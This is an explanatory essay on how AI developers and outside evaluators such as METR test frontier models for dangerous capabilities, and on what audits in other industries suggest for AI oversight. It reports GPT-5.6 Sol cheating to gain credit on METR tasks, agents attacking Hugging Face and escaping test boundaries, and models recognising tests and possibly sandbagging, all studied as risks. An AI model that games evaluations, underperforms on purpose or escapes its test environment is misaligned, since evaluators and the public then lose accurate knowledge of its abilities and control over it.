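METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published before its July assessment of Anthropic's models, found serious problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same option as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title named the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so METR thought the claim about all 16 was inaccurate.

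METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied danger, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If any of the eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out.

METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. Much of this evidence came after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in its decision. METR also doubted that the threshold was low enough, because progress could speed up dangerously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

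Anthropic admitted its case was weak, calling it "more tenuous than for any previous model". A wrong answer would also have changed little, because Anthropic was preparing the required case about sabotage risk anyway. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that the release was right but the system for deciding it had broken down, and that every other developer's system was worse.

### How later decisions were made

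Later that February, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold based mainly on how fast AI progresses. This measure has an advantage over a test because staff who use a model in their daily work have good reason to get the most out of it. But it detects an acceleration only after it has begun, and the result depends on the baseline. No fixed test score determines whether Anthropic has met the new threshold, which allowed the company to make two differing statements in November, one about Claude Mythos 5.2 and one about the company's direction.

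OpenAI has continued to use its own scale. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reported five tests of AI research and engineering, including one built from 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. It found modest improvement on the tests but did not rate the model High in AI self-improvement. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again placed all three new models below High, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the versions it released in August.

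METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, partly supports this. METR didn't think Sol met OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement. But High is a lower threshold, so a model can reach it while still well short of Critical.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's own behaviour can spoil a test even when the developer wants an accurate result. METR usually measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, the model often cheated by getting credit for tasks without properly doing them. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated.

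| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The figures differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the five cheated tasks, the rate is 60%, but it rests on only five tasks. METR lost the data from several of its most informative long tasks this way, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

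Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR's usual rule is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can do the work, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can. But the model may still be able to do it, so in a danger test the rule errs toward understating the model's ability, which suits the developer. The cheating may also show a worrying skill, as it did when agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test.

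The differences are large enough to change a decision. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and argued that even 20 hours would not be enough for the dangers it was examining, such as AI that made researchers more than ten times faster. A result clearly below 20 hours would therefore be reassuring. Sol's first estimate is below 20 hours, but its interval extends well above that, and the other two estimates are far above it.

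METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgement about Sol on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. These are decent grounds for thinking that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. But extrapolating from the trend would miss a model that breaks it, and the scores came from OpenAI, whose duties depended on the answer.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

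Cheating usually raises a score, but a model could also recognise a test for dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how well Opus 4.6 and two Anthropic models from 2025 recognise tests, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card.

| | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Opus 4.5 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (2026) |
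|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model was the best at recognising tests, although it mentioned them least. A developer that counted only mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. The results for pairs are the easiest to interpret, because guessing would give 50%, while the last row is harder without knowing how often each model mistook real use for a test.

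A model that recognises a test distorts the measurement of its ability only if it then performs differently. If a model able to pass 60% of tasks recognised 45.5% of them as tests and failed all of those on purpose, it would pass about 33% (0.6 × 0.545). That error is about the same size as the one in the earlier example of weak elicitation, but a better harness wouldn't correct it.

There is no evidence that Opus 4.6 sandbagged. Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones without finding any explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of the model performed markedly worse than earlier ones. It found eight among about 200 and could explain six. The other two concerned biology or other weapons-related subjects, and Anthropic thought harmless variation was the likely cause.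 It acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could still have escaped these checks.

In a further experiment, Anthropic partly suppressed the model's internal signals associated with being tested. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that the model wasn't holding back. But the model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Evaluation awareness may therefore distort tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do, which capability thresholds mostly depend on. This evidence is limited because the biology questions weren't among the tests that Anthropic's framework required, and the suppression reduced the model's awareness without eliminating it.

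Awareness can also leave a developer with no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another two days later. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. (Apollo and the Institute used different tests, which may explain why one saw frequent mentions and the other saw few.)

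Developers also depend on models to run tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate the model itself and to analyse the results. The company didn't consider this a significant risk because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Treating a model as over the line

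Developers can address much of this problem by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability whenever they can't rule it out, and applying the safeguards. A weak or spoiled test then leads to more protection instead of less. Developers also have a reason to build better tests, because they can avoid the expense of the safeguards only by showing convincingly that the model lacks the ability.

Companies have repeatedly applied stricter safeguards when tests couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. Three months before that launch, OpenAI had said that success on its three cyber tests wouldn't be enough for a High rating, so it could have cited that statement to rate the model lower. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out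 meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. OpenAI treats even Luna, the smallest of its GPT-5.6 models, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

If a company treats every model as dangerous, it blocks more legitimate questions from biologists and security staff. The larger problem is that the company still decides when it has ruled out an ability, as OpenAI did with the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

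Anthropic's treatment of biological weapons also varied with the level of danger. It gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards out of caution, but in February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold, though it admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out level on all six of its short computational biology tasks. Some evidence did support Anthropic's conclusion, since the experts' virus protocols still contained serious errors and specialists who tested the model found few original ideas. But the next tier of safeguards would also have been much more demanding.

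Before testing a model, a developer could publish the result that would rule the ability out, and then treat any other outcome as crossing the threshold, even if the model's behavior spoils the test or an outside tester doesn't have time to finish it. This would make the precaution harder to apply selectively.

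## Outside auditors, and the record of other industries that wrote their own rules

A developer that promises to treat every unclear test result as a warning still decides which results are clear. Outside auditors can make that decision instead, or at least show others how the developer made it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that mentions outside auditors. Factories, banks and nuclear power stations have had similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of them worked.

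### Five tests of an outside check

An auditor needs access to the company's records and a standard to judge them against, without which it can offer only an opinion. The company must not choose or pay its own auditor, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must also be free to publish its findings, since findings that only management reads put little pressure on management. Failing an audit must have consequences for the company, such as a fine, a delayed launch or a higher insurance premium.

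A restaurant inspector has all of this. She can walk into the kitchen, draws her salary from the city, posts the grade on the door, works from a written code and can close the place down. None of the voluntary arrangements for AI has all five. (The EU's AI Office has most of an inspector's powers, but it couldn't use them until August 2026.)

| Arrangement | Access | Choice and payment | Publication | Standard | If the developer does badly |
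|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests before a release | Days or weeks with the model | Developer invites; METR takes no fee | Developer may edit the summary | METR's own questions | Nothing fixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Government pays | Institute reports some results | Institute's own tests | Can't block a release |
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Almost the whole risk report | Anthropic selects, its Trust approves | Free, apart from confidential details | Quality of Anthropic's argument | Nothing fixed |
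| METR's team inside Anthropic | Close to that of a risk-assessment employee | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee | No veto, narrow redactions | None agreed | Nothing fixed |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Agreed case by case | OpenAI chooses | Varies by assessor | Agreed questions | Nothing fixed |
| White House accord | Not specified | Company chooses | Not specified | Not specified | No penalty |
| Public ratings | Public documents and survey answers | Rater decides | Free | Published criteria | Bad publicity |

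### Tests before a release

METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It wrote a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final wording. METR warned that it had not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policy. However good the evaluation was, readers could therefore learn little from it about whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

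METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Donors fund it instead, and its *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But METR needs developers to invite it back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators say they tried not to encourage comparisons between companies on safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR also acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer rules on disclosure.

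METR can still be blunt. In the May review that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) also concluded that the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied heavily on unpublished internal evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR didn't assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to act on such a conclusion.

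Government institutes don't depend on fees or donors. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They published the technical report on November 19, 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. But the testing is voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could decline the next test.

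### Review under Anthropic's own policy

On paper, Anthropic has good rules for choosing reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and the people who do the work must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose revenue and reputation don't depend entirely on AI developers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

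Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its safety officer, chief executive, board or Trust can decide that the redactions are significant. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times, though that review may stay private. GovAI objects that Anthropic will in effect be assessing itself until it supports organisations that could review its reports. METR reviewed two sections of the August report, which is more than the policy requires.

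The timetable also weakens the review, because reviewers comment after management has made its decision. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within the next week and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could appear 37 days after the board first saw the report. Management can still change its mind at that point.

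About once a year, a different outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the Trust approved the METR team, but wouldn't assess whether Anthropic had judged the risk correctly.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei pledged on September 12 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun embedding evaluators, but on rather different terms.

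Six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. These are much better terms than METR had for Opus 5.5 a month earlier.

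SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it could lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report.

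Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators post inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them.

#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models,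 will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

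The publication terms are less restrictive than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusions if there are many.

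Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. This omission matters more to how far a framework binds OpenAI than the missing Slack access does, because Apollo could do excellent research on deceptive models without learning whether OpenAI skipped a test it had promised to run.

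#### What Anthropic redacted

METR had already published a report that Anthropic could redact, in a separate project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29 with access to training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

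Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since a report on the dangers of acceleration shouldn't cause more of it. But the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is independent but doesn't make the assessment transparent.

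The report may still have had some effect. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its November filing, though outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced it.

### The White House accord and state bills

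Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the accord of September 29. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. CNBC notes that the pledge left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and to whom they would report. Either a six-week pilot or permanent access to every internal system would satisfy it. OpenAI now presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

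State law could make outside audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but a developer's policy can change several times between audits. Anthropic had five successive versions of its policy in force between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so an annual auditor would have to work out which version applied on which day.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a reason to seek certification without penalizing those who fail. Certifiers might be lenient to attract clients, unless the state was willing to withdraw their designation. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them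 and take reports of misconduct. This could expose dishonest auditors, but the bill wouldn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

### Public ratings as pressure

Outside raters such as SaferAI, which scored the industry's frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that publishes an AI Safety Index, can grade any company without an invitation and explain their grades. The institute's highest grade in July 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic.

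Outside graders are limited to what companies publish or volunteer. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about outside testing, OpenAI listed several testers, including METR and Apollo Research. Another respondent declined to name the organisations it had used. A company can also dismiss a poor grade if the group that gave it campaigns for tighter control of AI.

There is some evidence that ratings lead companies to improve. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied 598 American companies and found that those with poor environmental ratings later improved more than the others. The effect came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply. AI developers might therefore respond to a bad grade by publishing a missing document, but they probably wouldn't delay a launch.

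### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of an alternative on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

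Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action.

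The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Honest reports also didn't produce the results alone, since the state could close a factory. But the trial is strong evidence that even trained auditors with full access will report what the client wants if the client hires and pays them.

### Rules without sanctions

American chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no outside audits, and the trade association didn't expel companies that ignored the codes.

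In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The initial difference between the groups could distort a simple comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for it in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and still found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme.

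As with early Responsible Care, companies get good publicity for signing the White House accord and face no set penalty for ignoring it. The comparison suggests that a signature alone is poor evidence that a company is acting more safely.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators tried something close to an AI safety framework when they let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold to cover losses. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks built and ran them.

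German banks moved their loans in stages from the standard rules to their own risk models, which allowed a comparison between the two. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests they knew the risk was greater than they were telling the regulator.

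In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the risk estimates that different American banks gave for the same borrower when they shared a large loan. Banks with less capital, which gained most from a low estimate, tended to report less risk. The difference was as much as a percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

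A developer that runs its own danger tests has a similar motive and similarly knows more than outsiders. AI regulators could copy the second study's method. If three evaluators tested the same model, and the one the developer had hired kept finding less danger than the other two, outsiders could see the bias without knowing the model's true ability.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant and grade it. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, after the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

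INPO keeps its reports confidential, so it fails the test of publication, but other pressures on operators make up for this. Every operator is a member. Chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO also has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which can shut a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan didn't address management's failings, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

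American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal regulation also became stricter and better operators bought up weak plants. INPO's inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure.

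### What carries over to AI

The small number of leading developers makes peer pressure plausible, as it was among nuclear operators. One developer's failure may also harm the others to some degree, since the FTC is investigating the whole industry and OpenAI isn't the only developer whose agents have escaped. But most American utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour how to run a safer plant. McCandlish's worry about helping rivals go faster would have made little sense to them. AI developers compete for the same customers, so in this respect AI is closer to banking and chemicals, where self-regulation has a worse record.

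The comparison with other industries is weakest on measurement. In Gujarat an engineer could return to the same chimney and check the reading against a legal limit. A bank's estimate can be checked against whether borrowers repay or default. An evaluator who says that a model won't resist human control has no such check, because the methods are unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. AEF-1, a standard mentioned in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), lays some groundwork by covering the independence, access and transparency of evaluations, but it doesn't define what a safe model looks like.

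AI also changes faster than a reactor. INPO's inspectors could return after two years and find largely the same reactor, whereas an AI evaluator who returns after six months may find a different model, new tests and a revised framework.

### The case against mandatory audits

The direct cost of an outside audit is modest for a large developer. A team of six auditors at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, the same as New York's maximum fine for one repeat violation. The time engineers spend answering the auditors' questions, and any delay to a release, would cost much more. Both costs would burden smaller developers, which is a reason to exempt them, as SB 53 does from its framework requirement.

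Security is a harder problem, because auditors with access to weights or training methods become targets themselves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. If each of three auditors had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be nearly 6%. Models can also go beyond the intended boundaries of outside tests, as they have in internal ones. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that this had happened in tests run by two of its external partners. Auditors can reduce the risk of a breach by working on the developer's premises and taking nothing away, but they then depend on the developer for tools and workspace.

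Few people can audit AI developers well. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. If a law required audits of every large developer at once, most of the certificates might come from people who didn't understand what they had seen. Those certificates could do harm, because a court or customer might believe them.

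Auditors can also come to depend on their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. A mandate that let developers choose their own auditors could recreate the old system in Gujarat, though the auditors would be better paid. A state could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors itself. New York's new office will already charge large developers for its own running costs, so adding a levy for audits wouldn't be a big change. Random assignment would help less in a field with only a handful of qualified evaluators, but a second team could still repeat some of the first team's tests.

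None of these objections is a strong reason not to audit the simplest questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, with monitoring switched on. An auditor can answer these with logs, a copy of the framework and the right to ask for both, even without a science of machine deception.
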